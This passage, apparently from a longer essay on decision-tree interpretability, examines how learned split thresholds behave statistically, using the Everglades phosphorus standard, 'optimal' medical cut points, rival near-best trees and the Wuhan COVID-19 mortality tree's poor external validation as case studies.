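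Few applicants earn exactly the threshold amount, but moving the threshold can also change the practical advice given to applicants who earn less. Suppose the lender tells the applicant who earns 33 thousand how much extra income would have been enough. With a threshold of 34.5 thousand, the answer is just over 1.5 thousand, and with a threshold of 37 thousand, it is just over 4 thousand. Each answer is correct for its model, and both models fit the eight loan histories.

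Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input, is uninformative if the tree could be arbitrarily deep. A deep enough tree can have leaves so small that it could predict anything on a finite set of other cases and still give the same SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative once people know a limit on the tree's depth. Rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the model nearly always predicts this" have the same weakness.

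A path through a tree is a rule without exceptions, because every case that meets all its conditions gets the same prediction. Such rules are informative at any depth, since they fix the prediction for a whole region of possible cases. Dropping redundant tests from the path makes the region larger. For example, "Less than two years in the job" covers applicants at every income, while the full path covers only those above 34.5 thousand. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. A long path can be informative but of little use because it describes only a handful of possible applicants.

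### How large a tree people can follow

Rudin suggests that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. The number didn't come from watching people read trees, so it is only a rough guide. A path through a six-level tree has at most six tests, which is within the limit, but the whole tree can have 64 leaves, which is far beyond it. An applicant could check every step of one refusal and still have little idea how the lender treats anyone else. Checking the path may be enough to spot a mistyped income, but a regulator who wants to know the lender's policy needs to understand the whole tree.

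Removing redundant tests makes long paths easier to follow. Izza and colleagues describe a path of 19 tests in a published tree for diagnosing heart disease. They inspected it by hand and found that at least ten of the tests were unnecessary, which leaves at most nine, the top of Rudin's range.

Combining several conditions in each test can also shorten a tree. Carbonnel and colleagues give a two-level tree for deciding whether to buy a car. Its first test is whether the car has fewer than three seats or a safety rating below medium. Trees of this type were on average about 1% more accurate than ordinary three-level trees on the same data. But a tree with fewer levels can be harder to explain, because finding even one abductive explanation is NP-hard in general when tests are compound, although it stays easy for some kinds of test.

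### What remains of Rudin's claim

Izza and colleagues conclude that it is a misconception to think that trees explain their own predictions. This seems too strong. They equate interpretability with short explanations, but a path with an unnecessary test is still accurate, though longer than it should be, because it records comparisons that the program made. Rudin's example about race uses the same standard of accuracy, since the explanation there fails because the model never used race. However, a path doesn't reliably show which facts the prediction depended on, which is usually what a refused applicant wants to know.

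Rudin's claim that post-hoc explanations must be wrong is also too broad. It holds for a simpler model that stands in for an entire black box. But "this lender refuses everyone with less than two years in the job" is also a post-hoc explanation, and it has no exceptions. It can be exact because it describes only part of the model. In principle, someone could give an equally exact explanation of a neural network's output.

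The practical difference is that exact explanations are easier to find for trees. Izza and colleagues note that finding them is computationally hard for several other kinds of model. For the Interpretable AI trees, their program removed the redundancy from a whole tree in under half a second. This is an advantage of trees, though a narrower one than Rudin first claimed. In their 2025 paper, Rudin and her co-authors acknowledge that trees "can be misleading" and offer the formulas as a remedy.

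The sceptical argument is also somewhat stronger for a tree with several splits. With the stump, the lender could at least say that which side of 34.5 thousand an applicant's income fell on mattered to the output. In a larger tree, somebody has to check whether it did. It made no difference for the applicant who earned 50 thousand and had just started a job.

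## What a learned threshold estimates

With eight past loans, the lender can't tell whether anything about repayment changes at an income of 34.5 thousand. Even if the lender had a record of every possible applicant, the search would still return a single best threshold, whether or not repayment changed abruptly anywhere. A threshold learned from a sample estimates that best threshold, which is often less interesting than people expect.

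### The best single jump

Write f(x) for the average outcome among cases whose input equals x, such as the share of applicants with income x who default. A stump replaces this curve with two flat levels and one jump between them. Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence Sets for Split Points in Decision Trees*, define the target of the search as the jump d and the levels L and R that come closest to the outcomes Y of the whole population. In symbols, they minimise the average of

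(Y − L)² for cases with x ≤ d, and (Y − R)² for cases with x > d.

The minimising d is the population threshold. The definition also covers trees that use Gini impurity. If default is coded as 1 and repayment as 0, the Gini impurity of a leaf is twice its average squared error, so both scores give the same threshold.

For any given d, the best L is the average outcome at or below d, and the best R is the average outcome above it. To find the best d, imagine moving it slightly to the right, so that a thin slice of cases at d passes from the upper leaf to the lower one. The squared distance between their average outcome and their leaf's level changes from (f(d) − R)² to (f(d) − L)². If that is a reduction, the move was worth making, and if it is an increase, a move to the left would have been. At the best threshold of a continuous curve, neither move helps, so the two distances are equal:

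f(d) = (L + R) / 2

At the threshold d, the curve is halfway between the two leaf averages, L and R. It need not have any other special feature there. Because L and R are averages over everyone on each side, the threshold depends even on cases far from it.

The simplest example is f(x) = x. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the leaf averages are d/2 and (1 + d)/2. The halfway point between them is (1 + 2d)/4, which equals d only when d = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, the averages are d/2 and (0.6 + d)/2, and the threshold is 0.3. The line is the same in both cases, and only the population has changed. The lender's threshold moved from 40 to 35 thousand for the same reason when the richest applicants dropped out.

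Some curves have more than one best threshold. Banerjee and McKeague give the example f(x) = x², with x spread evenly from −1 to 1. The leaf averages are (d² − d + 1)/3 and (d² + d + 1)/3, and the condition becomes d² = 1/2, so −0.71 and 0.71 are equally good thresholds. Two analysts with separate samples from this population could easily report thresholds near opposite ends of the range, even if both searched correctly. Banerjee and McKeague advise against using a stump unless there is reason to think that the outcome generally rises or generally falls with the input.

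If the risk of default were instead 60% up to some income and 20% above it, the best threshold would be that income for any mix of applicants with some people on both sides. Such a jump might come from nature, as when water freezes, or from people, as when doctors start a treatment at a fixed test result. An analyst can look for a jump by refitting the stump on different parts of the population. If the threshold moves with the middle of each group, it probably doesn't mark a jump.

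### How slowly a threshold settles

The error of most statistical estimates shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. Banerjee and McKeague show that the error of a threshold fitted to a smooth curve shrinks more slowly, with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data. If the curve has a true jump, the threshold's error shrinks almost in proportion to the sample size, so halving it takes roughly twice as much data.

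A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose a candidate threshold misses the best one by a small distance t. On a smooth curve, the cases in between have outcomes that average almost exactly halfway between L and R, so it hardly matters which leaf they go to, and the penalty for the miss grows only as t². Chance variation in these cases changes the score by about √(t/n), where n is the sample size. The search can't reliably rule out a miss until the penalty exceeds this variation, which happens when t is about 1/n^(1/3). At a jump, each misplaced case adds the full difference between the levels to the error, so the penalty grows in proportion to t, and the same comparison gives a miss of about 1/n.

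The estimated levels in the leaves converge as slowly as the threshold does, because they depend on where it falls. Banerjee and McKeague correct an earlier proof that assumed otherwise. A 75% risk estimated in a leaf is therefore less certain than a 75% share in a group fixed in advance.

These rates also make it risky to assume that the curve has a jump. Methods designed for change points give confidence intervals suited to the fast rate. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.) On a smooth curve, those intervals are much too narrow, and the analyst ends up confident about the location of a jump that doesn't exist.

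When theory is hard to apply, analysts usually measure uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw many new samples from the data, with replacement and of the same size as the original, and see how much the estimate varies. This fails for thresholds because the bootstrap treats the original sample as if it were the population. Near the threshold, the population score is a smooth curve with one lowest point, but the sample score is jagged, and its lowest point is partly an accident that carries over to the new samples. Subsampling, which draws much smaller samples without replacement, does work if the analyst rescales the results for the cube-root rate.

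Banerjee and McKeague tested several kinds of interval on simulated data. The input ranged from 0 to 1, the average outcome rose in an S-shape that was steepest in the middle, and the true threshold was 0.5. The standard interval is the estimate plus or minus a margin. The error-based interval contains every threshold that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. The table shows the average widths of intervals meant to contain the true threshold 95% of the time, with the share that did in brackets.

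| Cases | Subsampling | Standard | Error-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.326 (95.7%) | 0.231 (88.3%) | 0.345 (95.7%) |
| 200 | 0.200 (97.8%) | 0.167 (92.6%) | 0.198 (95.9%) |
| 500 | 0.136 (99.1%) | 0.123 (94.7%) | 0.128 (94.8%) |
| 2,000 | 0.090 (94.4%) | 0.077 (95.4%) | 0.074 (93.9%) |

With 75 cases, a valid interval for the threshold covers about a third of the input's range. The standard interval becomes three times narrower with 27 times as many cases, closely matching the cube root of the increase. The intervals would probably perform worse on real data, because the standard and error-based intervals used facts about the curve that an analyst would have to estimate, and the subsample size was chosen through trial runs on the true model.

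Thresholds converge faster when the outcomes contain no noise. This is true of a surrogate tree, which imitates a black box, because the analyst can query the black box for as many exact answers as the tree needs. Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, derive an error proportional to 1/n for such trees. This rate looks optimistic for an ordinary search, because their proof weights each point by its distance from its neighbour. Without the weights, the random spacing of the points should slow the rate to about the square root, which is still faster than the cube root. But a stable threshold in a surrogate tree describes the black box, and it can be as arbitrary a summary of that model as a threshold of 0.5 is of a straight line.

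### Phosphorus in the Everglades

Florida once had to decide whether a decision tree's threshold could set an environmental standard. Farm fertiliser had been washing phosphorus into the Everglades, a huge wetland whose plants and animals are adapted to water with very little phosphorus. A 1994 state law called for a limit that would prevent an "imbalance in natural populations of aquatic flora or fauna", and the state had to turn that phrase into a number.

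Between 1992 and 1998, the Duke University Wetlands Center added phosphorus to channels at two unpolluted sites, so that its concentration varied along each channel, and recorded how sensitive species responded. The researchers fitted decision trees to the results and took the first threshold for each species or group to be the concentration at which the ecosystem goes out of balance.

Banerjee and McKeague reanalysed the data for one species, the purple bladderwort, which ecologists regard as a key to the health of the marsh. They had 340 observations of its stem density, each paired with the six-month average phosphorus concentration. The best threshold was 12.8 parts per billion (ppb). The 95% interval was 8.5 to 17.1 ppb by subsampling and 7.1 to 26.1 ppb by the error-based method. Two less stable methods gave 0.7 to 24.9 ppb and 9.7 to 37.1 ppb. A smooth curve through the same data showed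 the bladderwort declining fairly steadily as phosphorus rose, with no abrupt change near 12.8 ppb. They had also pooled four rounds of data collection with different water levels, because each round had too few observations to analyse separately.

The state's environment department disputed the Duke group's reading. In *Development of a Numeric Phosphorus Criterion for the Everglades Protection Area*, Payne, Weaver and Bennett (2003) accept that a tree's first threshold has a clear statistical meaning, as the best fit with one jump, but object that "no ecological justification for this type of change point is provided". They also point out that the Duke group measured its uncertainty with the bootstrap, which doesn't work for thresholds.

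Some of their other objections did not concern trees. Many of the phosphorus measurements came from periods when test samples that should have contained no phosphorus were contaminated, and the experiment was short compared with the decades of pollution in parts of the marsh. The Duke group had also averaged the thresholds of different species and groups, first recommending 20 ppb and then, after a reanalysis, 15.6. The individual thresholds ran from about 11 to 24 ppb, with the bladderwort's below the average. A limit of 15.6 ppb would therefore have let phosphorus rise past the levels at which, by the Duke group's own estimates, the more sensitive species changed.

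The department used a different method to set its number. It identified ten monitoring stations where the marsh was still close to its natural state and calculated the long-term average concentration there, with a margin for uncertainty. Different versions of the calculation gave between 8.8 and 10.7 ppb, and the department proposed 10. The law had set 10 ppb as the default if the state failed to adopt a limit by the end of 2003.

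Florida adopted 10 ppb. The rule, which appears in the Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *Water Quality Standards for Phosphorus within the Everglades Protection Area* (2005), defines the limit as a long-term geometric mean, a kind of average that gives less weight to brief spikes. For two large sections of the marsh, it sets four tests:

- The five-year average across all stations must be at most 10 ppb.
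- The yearly average across all stations must be at most 10 ppb in three years out of five.
- The same yearly average must never exceed 11 ppb.
- No single station may average more than 15 ppb in a year.

The rule was still in the state code that the Florida Department of Environmental Protection updated in August 2024.

The bladderwort data could not have settled the dispute, because 10 and 15.6 ppb both lie inside all four intervals. Banerjee and McKeague concede that the threshold may be only crudely related to biology, but they defend estimating it when nothing better is available. They suggest that regulators could use the lower end of the interval as a protective level. This seems reasonable, since it accounts for the threshold's uncertainty and relies on the threshold only as a summary of a gradual decline. The limit would then have been 8.5 or 7.1 ppb, stricter than the one Florida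 chose.

### "Optimal" cut points in medicine

Medical researchers often want to divide patients into high-risk and low-risk groups by the level of some marker, such as a protein in a tumour. A common method is to try every observed level as the threshold, test whether the two groups differ in survival, and report the threshold with the smallest P-value. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the marker had nothing to do with survival. Fitting a decision stump uses the same search but scores the thresholds differently.

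Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned against choosing the threshold with the smallest P-value in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. Altman (1998) repeated the warning in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* because cancer journals kept publishing such results. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one useless marker in twenty, but picking the best of many thresholds raises that rate to about 40%. A smallest P-value of 0.002 is then only as strong as 0.05 from a single test. In one breast cancer study that Altman criticises, correcting for the search raised the P-value from 0.0224 to 0.29 for one marker and from 0.0028 to 0.06 for another.

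The practice continues. An earlier study had linked a gene called TMEM164 to survival in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, by dividing patients at a threshold it did not specify. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link in three other sets of patients. When they searched for the best threshold, they found one that separated out a group who died at 1.83 times the rate of the rest (P = 0.004), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the search. When they used the gene's full range of activity instead of two groups and combined all the patients, they found no clear relation with survival.

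The search also exaggerates real effects, because it partly selects for thresholds where chance enlarged the difference. In *A simulation study of cross validation*, Faraggi and Simon (1996) found that searched thresholds overstated the difference in risk by about 10%. That error is modest compared with the false alarms, so the greater danger is probably that researchers will report markers that don't matter.

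In heart failure, the amount of oxygen a patient can take up during hard exercise does predict risk, but the risk changes gradually. Guidelines have used a threshold of 14 ml per kg per minute to help decide who needs a transplant. Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014), in *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, collected 33 studies that had tested a threshold for this measure. In the 18 studies that found a significant difference, the thresholds ranged from 10 to 18 and closely followed the average uptake of each study's own patients (a correlation of 0.86). The other 15 studies had tested thresholds about three times as far from their patients' average. The guideline threshold of 14 was significant in 44% of the studies that tested it, compared with 92% for other values.

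The patient data follow the same pattern as the straight-line example. Results for two other heart measures were similar, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. For one of them, a hormone called BNP, nine of the 19 studies with significant results used a threshold exactly equal to their own patients' median, which guarantees a close match.

Simulations avoid that problem. Giannoni and colleagues created 1,500 imaginary patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly from almost 0 to 15%. The search always found a "best" threshold near the middle, and when the researchers restricted it to patients with lower or higher risk, the threshold shifted accordingly. They also simulated risks with a real step, which the search found reliably if the step was large compared with the slope around it or if risk was flat on both sides. The researchers recommend plotting a flexible curve of risk with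 its margin of error and looking for a step. A similar curve showed Banerjee and McKeague that the bladderwort's decline was gradual.

### Inputs with many values

A tree-learning algorithm searches over inputs as well as thresholds, which biases it toward inputs with many distinct values. A yes-or-no input offers one possible split, while an income recorded to the nearest pound may offer thousands, and each is another chance to score well by luck. Statisticians including Carolin Strobl and Torsten Hothorn have studied this bias in trees and random forests.

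The advantage is large even with eight cases. Suppose three of eight applicants default, each has a different income, and four own a car. Neither income nor car ownership is related to default. In six out of seven random arrangements, the car split puts one defaulter on one side and two on the other, which gives an impurity of 0.4375. An income split can always give a lower impurity than that, because separating the lowest earner from everyone else gives 0.357 if that person defaulted and 0.429 if not. Over all possible arrangements, the program chooses income 86% of the time and the car 12% of the time, with ties in the rest. A reader who saw income at the top of the tree might reasonably conclude that it mattered more than owning a car.

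### Splits near the edge

In that example, income gave the best split by cutting off a single person at the end of the range. This happens in large data sets too, when an input has little or no relation to the outcome. *Classification and Regression Trees* described the pattern, which statisticians call end-cut preference, in 1984. With one useless input and enough data, the first split almost always leaves one side with a tiny share of the cases.

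In pure noise, thresholds near the edges of the range offer more chances of an extreme score, even though every threshold has the same expected score and the scoring rule gives little weight to small groups. Near an edge, each extra case changes the small group's average a good deal, so the scores of neighbouring thresholds are almost independent. In the middle, one more case among hundreds changes the average very little, so neighbouring thresholds have nearly the same score.

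So a steady trend moves the threshold towards the middle of the data, and noise moves it towards the ends. Deep in a tree, earlier splits have already accounted for most of the trend, so there is more reason to suspect that a threshold near the edge of its group comes from noise.

### Corrections and what they leave

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold before looking at the outcomes. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies* (REMARK) notes that a split at the median, or at another percentile fixed in advance, introduces no bias, although it still discards information. *Categorising continuous variables* (Altman, 1991) recommends at least three groups, because two can't show a relation that rises and then falls. Similarly, x² falls and then rises, so a split at zero would show no difference between the two groups.

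Researchers who search for a threshold can correct the P-value for the number and overlap of the thresholds they tried, as Donnini and colleagues did. PrognoScan, a database that links genes to cancer survival, applies this kind of correction automatically and excludes thresholds that would put less than a tenth of the patients on one side.

Conditional inference trees, which Hothorn and others developed, build the correction into the tree. CART chooses the input and the threshold in one search. A conditional inference tree first tests whether each input is related to the outcome, adjusting for the number of inputs, and stops growing if none passes. It looks for a threshold only after choosing an input. Each input gets one test however many values it has, so income is no longer favored over the car for having more values. But the tree still picks the best-scoring threshold, and when the outcome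 changes in a straight line with the input, that threshold will still follow the middle of the population.

Another approach is to split the sample, using one part to choose the thresholds and the rest to estimate the levels in the leaves. Chance patterns that favored a threshold in the first part don't carry over to the second, so the estimates are no longer exaggerated. Researchers call such trees "honest." But each step then has fewer cases, and eight loans would hardly be enough for either.

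Honesty matters most in causal trees, which are used to find groups that respond differently to a treatment. A threshold in such a tree might separate patients whom a drug helps from patients whom it doesn't, so a patient could miss out on a useful treatment if the threshold is wrong. In *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025) examine these trees under easy conditions, a randomised experiment in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Every threshold the tree reports is therefore spurious, and the only question is how much harm it does.

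They prove that the harm can be serious for some people. The tree can split near the edge and create a leaf with very few cases, where the estimated effect may be far from the truth, and the probability of this doesn't vanish as the data grow. The largest error anywhere in the tree can then shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size n. For example, this error has some fixed probability of staying above a floor proportional to 1/n^0.05, and a thousand times as much data lowers that floor by only about 30%. The same increase would reduce the error of an ordinary average to about a thirtieth.

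Honest trees do hardly any better. They estimate the effect from fresh cases, but a leaf that covers a tiny part of the range contains few of them too. Splitting the sample removes only a factor of √(log log n), which grows extremely slowly with n.

The average error across all cases can still be small, because few cases fall in the bad leaves, so an analyst who checks only average accuracy would miss the problem. In simulations with 1,000 cases and two inputs, Cattaneo and colleagues found the smallest errors in the middle of the data and the largest towards the edges, and errors grew as the trees got deeper. They found the same pattern in real data from a job-training experiment, after shuffling the records to break any link between people's characteristics and their outcomes. A patient with an unusual age or test result would therefore be more likely to get a poor prediction.

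The proof allows leaves of any size, but most analysts set a minimum. A fixed minimum helps but doesn't solve the problem, however large the study, because if a leaf may hold as few as ten cases, its estimate may be no better than an average of ten. A minimum that grows with the sample would fix this, but it might merge a small group with its neighbours even when that group really does respond differently. Requiring every split to put a fair share of cases on each side has a similar drawback, since the tree may need several splits to reach a group that one uneven split could have isolated.

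Another option is to use a random forest. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) proves that random forests can be as accurate as possible in a setting of this kind, where single trees fail. A forest averages many trees with different thresholds, which gives the patient a better estimate but leaves no single threshold to read.

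## Rival trees and the COVID-19 mortality model

A lender who wants a readable threshold has to choose one tree, but the data often support several about equally well. These trees may use different thresholds or different inputs altogether. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. The collection of all near-best trees is called the Rashomon set.

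### Two rules for eight applicants

The set for the eight loan applicants is small enough to work out by hand. A tree's score is its number of training errors plus its number of leaves, and lower is better. The stumps at 26.5 and 34.5 thousand each make one error and have two leaves, so both score 3, and no tree does better. With a margin of half a point, a tree must score at most 3.5 to be in the set.

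Any tree with four or more leaves scores at least 4, even with no errors. A tree with three leaves could qualify only by making no errors, and none can, because the outcome switches three times as income rises. The other stumps make at least two errors, so they score at least 4. Lending to everyone uses one leaf and makes three errors, so it also scores 4. Only the two stumps remain, if thresholds in the same gap count as one.

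TreeFARMS, introduced by Xin and colleagues in 2022, lists whole Rashomon sets by the same kind of elimination. It calculates the lowest score that any completion of a half-built tree could reach, and if that score is over the limit, it discards all the completions. Optimal-tree algorithms use such bounds to find a single best tree, whereas TreeFARMS keeps every tree within the limit. Different orders of tests often lead to the same group of cases, so the program solves each group once and reuses the answer.

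The lists can still be very long (the rearrest data has 12,785 near-best trees), and their length depends on the margin a person chooses. If the lender widens the margin from half a point to a full point, the list also includes stumps at 22, 30 and 40.5 thousand, the four-leaf tree that makes no errors, and the policy of lending to everyone, which has no threshold.

### What the good trees share

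The two stumps give different decisions for everyone who earns more than 26.5 and at most 34.5 thousand. The applicant on 33 thousand, for example, is refused under one tree and gets a loan under the other. A lender who cites 34.5 describes its own tree correctly, but it could have used the other tree without scoring worse. It could even have searched the set for the tree that gave the most convenient reason. On this view, the explanation from any single tree is arbitrary.

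Rival trees can still support the same conclusions. Both stumps refuse an applicant with an income of 24 thousand and approve one with 52 thousand, and both assign the higher default rate to lower incomes, so these results don't depend on which tree the program returned. The same reasoning applies to inputs. If every good tree uses income, the other inputs probably can't replace it, but if only half do, something else in the data can.

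These views are compatible, since the threshold can be arbitrary even if the link between low income and default is not. But agreement among the trees can't correct a fault in the data, because they were all fitted to data from the same eight people. If the lender had recorded incomes after the defaults, every tree would have the same flaw.

### How far a tree moves

Rival trees become a practical problem when an organisation retrains its model. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, describe a hospital that starts with few patient records and refits its tree as more arrive. If many trees have nearly the same score, a few new patients can change which one scores best, and the doctors get a tree that looks quite different from the one they had learned to use.

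To measure the change, Bertsimas and Digalakis treat a tree as a collection of paths and match the paths of the old tree with those of the new one as closely as possible. For numerical inputs, the distance between two matched paths is

the sum over inputs of (difference in upper limits + difference in lower limits) / (2 × the input's range), plus a penalty if the two predictions differ.

In the loan data, incomes run from 20 to 60 thousand, a range of 40. Moving the stump's threshold from 34.5 to 26.5 changes one limit in each leaf by 8, so each pair of paths is 8/80 = 0.1 apart and the total distance is 0.2. If the new stump tests time in the job instead of income, the total is 1, whatever the two thresholds are. Changing the input increases the distance much more than moderately changing the threshold, which seems right for a reader who has to explain the tree.

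The measure is meant to be unaffected by the order of the tests, but this holds only when reordering leaves the paths unchanged. If time in the job ranges from zero to ten years, the income-first and job-first versions of the lender's two-condition tree are about 0.28 apart, although they give every applicant the same decision.

Bertsimas and Digalakis then use the measure to pick stable trees from a collection of candidates. In six medical case studies, including predictions of blood clots after vein treatment and deaths from spleen injuries, the selected trees were on average 38% more stable and had 4.6% less predictive power. A hospital that retrains its model every month might accept less predictive power for more stability, while one that makes a single high-stakes prediction per patient might not.

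A stable threshold also doesn't have to mark a real change, because large samples from the same straight-line relation will all give nearly the same threshold.

Saveliev and colleagues instead test how stable the inputs are by refitting their models on 100 random halves of the data. In one study, the models had to distinguish 1,860 stretches of mouse DNA that quickly regain a chemical mark from 3,929 that regain it slowly. Every type of model that could represent the density of CpG (the letter C followed by G) selected it, but the measure varied. Some used a raw count, some compared the count with the number expected by chance, and some counted distinct six-letter patterns containing CpG.

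Someone comparing the models input by input would see these versions as rival explanations. Saveliev and colleagues merged them into one concept, which alone reached an AUC of 0.84, while models with ten inputs reached at most 0.87. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) Models limited to the letters at fixed positions reached 0.64 and had no stable inputs.

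CpG density was selected as an input in every half of the data, which is good evidence that it matters for the prediction but doesn't support a particular threshold. One of the trees splits at a CpG count of 4, and the repeated selection gives no reason to prefer 4 to 5.

### A tree for COVID-19 deaths

Early in the pandemic, hospitals urgently needed to know which patients were likely to die. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, offered a tree that a doctor could memorise. They used blood samples from 485 patients in Wuhan and narrowed more than 70 measurements down to three. LDH is an enzyme that leaks out of damaged tissue, hs-CRP is a protein that rises with inflammation, and lymphocytes are a type of white blood cell. The tree works as follows:

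1. If LDH is at least 365 units per litre, predict death.
2. Otherwise, if hs-CRP is below 41.2 mg per litre, predict survival.
3. Otherwise, predict survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells, and death if they don't.

Yan and colleagues reported predicting the outcome with over 90% accuracy more than ten days in advance. They also interpreted the first split medically, noting that high LDH fits what doctors know about tissue breakdown in pneumonia and other diseases.

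The main test used 110 further patients, of whom 13 died. *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues, 2021) reports results of 100% for survival and 81% for mortality. The 81% must be precision, the share of predicted deaths that occurred. It can't be recall, the share of actual deaths that the tree predicted, because 10 out of 13 is 77% and 11 out of 13 is 85%. The numbers fit if the tree predicted 16 deaths, including all 13 that occurred, which would make its recall 100%.

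That result was lucky. Other researchers kept the three inputs and retrained the tree 1,000 times, each time on a random 70% of the 351 patients with complete measurements. They tested every version on the same 110 patients. Recall for deaths ranged from 0.62 to 1, with a mean of 0.86, so the worst trees missed five of the 13 deaths. Precision ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.70. The published tree's recall and precision were both at the top of these ranges.

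The 1,000 trees differed only in which 246 or so patients they learned from. A hospital that drew a different random sample of the same patients would have published a different tree, with the same inputs and probably a less impressive result. The test was also so small that even 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true recall of about 75%.

### The rule in other hospitals

Two replies in the same journal applied the rule to new patients. Quanjel and colleagues used Dutch hospital patients, and Dupuis and colleagues used French intensive care patients. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) later compared the rule's performance on both groups and on patients from Wuhan. Makhija and colleagues tested the rule at two hospitals in New Delhi.

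| Patients | Deaths that the rule predicted | Survivals that it predicted | Death predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, original test | 13 of 13 | 94 of 97 (97%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Wuhan, larger group | 144 of 154 (94%) | 152 of 190 (80%) | 144 of 182 (79%) |
| Netherlands | 53 of 61 (87%) | 97 of 244 (40%) | 53 of 200 (27%) |
| France, intensive care | 39 of 42 (93%) | 13 of 74 (18%) | 39 of 100 (39%) |
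| India | 22 of 25 (88%) | 62 of 95 (65%) | 22 of 55 (40%) |

The counts in the middle three rows are reconstructed from the rule's reported scores. Chatterjee and colleagues label these scores "sensitivity" and "specificity", but they match the numbers of patients only if they are the shares of survival and death predictions that were correct. Interpreted that way, they give whole numbers of patients in all three groups and reproduce the AUCs in the same table.

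Everywhere outside Wuhan, the rule still predicted most of the deaths, but it also predicted death for a large share of the people who lived. In the French group it predicted death for 100 of 116 patients, which does little to help a doctor decide who needs attention first.

Makhija and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of the Dutch one because they found the rule better at predicting death than survival, while the Dutch reply found it better at predicting survival. The contrast probably comes from comparing recall with precision. Of the patients the rule predicted would survive, 92% survived in the Netherlands and 95% in India, and most of its death predictions were wrong in both countries.

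Chatterjee and colleagues also tested a model that used only the patient's age. Its AUC was higher than the rule's in the Netherlands (0.775 against 0.633) and in France (0.645 against 0.552), although the French difference could easily be due to chance. Even in Wuhan, where the rule had the higher AUC (0.868 against 0.833), the difference was not statistically significant.

Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, suggests that overfitting may explain the rule's poor results elsewhere. The spread among the 1,000 retrained trees makes this a plausible partial explanation. But overfitting would normally produce mistakes in both directions, and the mistakes abroad were overwhelmingly false predictions of death, so something else also pushed the predictions that way.

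### Blood from the last day

One likely cause is the choice of blood samples. Karthikeyan, Garg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* that Yan and colleagues trained and tested their tree on each patient's final sample. By the time survivors gave that sample, they were nearly well enough to go home. A tree trained on survivors only at that stage may well mistake ordinary illness at admission for a sign that the patient will die.

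The Indian results fit this explanation. Using blood taken at admission, the rule correctly predicted survival for 91% of survivors with mild illness, 74% with moderate illness and only 33% with severe illness. The rule was detecting how ill people were when they arrived, and many very ill people recover.

The rule also did worse on samples in the original data that were taken longer before the outcome. Karthikeyan and colleagues report that its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.97 one day before the outcome to 0.68 at 17 days. They add that most samples in the original accuracy check were taken close to the outcome, so the overall figure obscured much of the decline.

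Early blood samples can still help predict mortality. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, trained models on admission samples from 1,352 other Wuhan patients and found them about as accurate as models trained on final samples. The admission tree needed more tests, but it also had LDH at the top. Their best forest was 97% accurate on 81 German patients, but predicting survival for everyone would have been 89% accurate, since only nine died. The problem with the original rule is that its thresholds came from one stage of the illness and doctors would have had to use them at another.

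### An LDH of 365

Another cause is that an LDH value of 365 can mean different things in different laboratories. Makhija and colleagues explain that hospitals use two kinds of LDH test, which run the same chemical reaction in opposite directions. One has a normal range of 135 to 250 and the other 240 to 480, so 365 is almost one and a half times the upper limit on the first scale but normal on the second. The Indian hospitals used the second kind, so the researchers had to convert every value before applying the rule, a step the tree does not mention.

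*Machine learning, whole genome sequencing, and Mendelian randomization* (Lantieri, Croci and colleagues, 2026) reports data from an Italian hospital where the normal range for LDH is 208 to 378. The 44 tested patients who were never ill enough to need a hospital bed had a median LDH of 386. Without a conversion, the Wuhan rule would have predicted death for more than half of them.

The LDH threshold of 365 divides patients very differently across the data sets that Chatterjee and colleagues collected. More than three-quarters of the Wuhan survivors had an LDH below 365. In a separate group of 1,359 patients, the median among survivors was exactly 365, so the first split alone would have predicted death for about half the people who lived. In an Italian group, the median among patients who died was 370, so nearly half of the deaths were below the threshold. Differences between laboratories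 and between patients may account for this variation.

The link between high LDH and death held up much better than the tree's exact threshold. In all of these groups, LDH was higher among the patients who died. *Development and validation of a prognostic nomogram for predicting in-hospital mortality*, a study of 4,086 patients in two other Wuhan hospitals, also kept LDH as one of eight independent predictors. In a Japanese registry, LDH on day eight predicted death better than any other laboratory value, according to *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor*.

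### Different patients, same tree

A rule can also become less reliable where the outcome it predicts is rarer, even if its thresholds and inputs are sound. Of the 375 patients in the original training data, 46% died, compared with 2.4% in the two other Wuhan hospitals. If the tree performed as well there as in its first test, with perfect recall and three false alarms for every 97 survivors, then among 1,000 patients it would correctly predict all 24 deaths but also predict death for about 30 of the 976 survivors. Its precision would fall from 81% to 44%.

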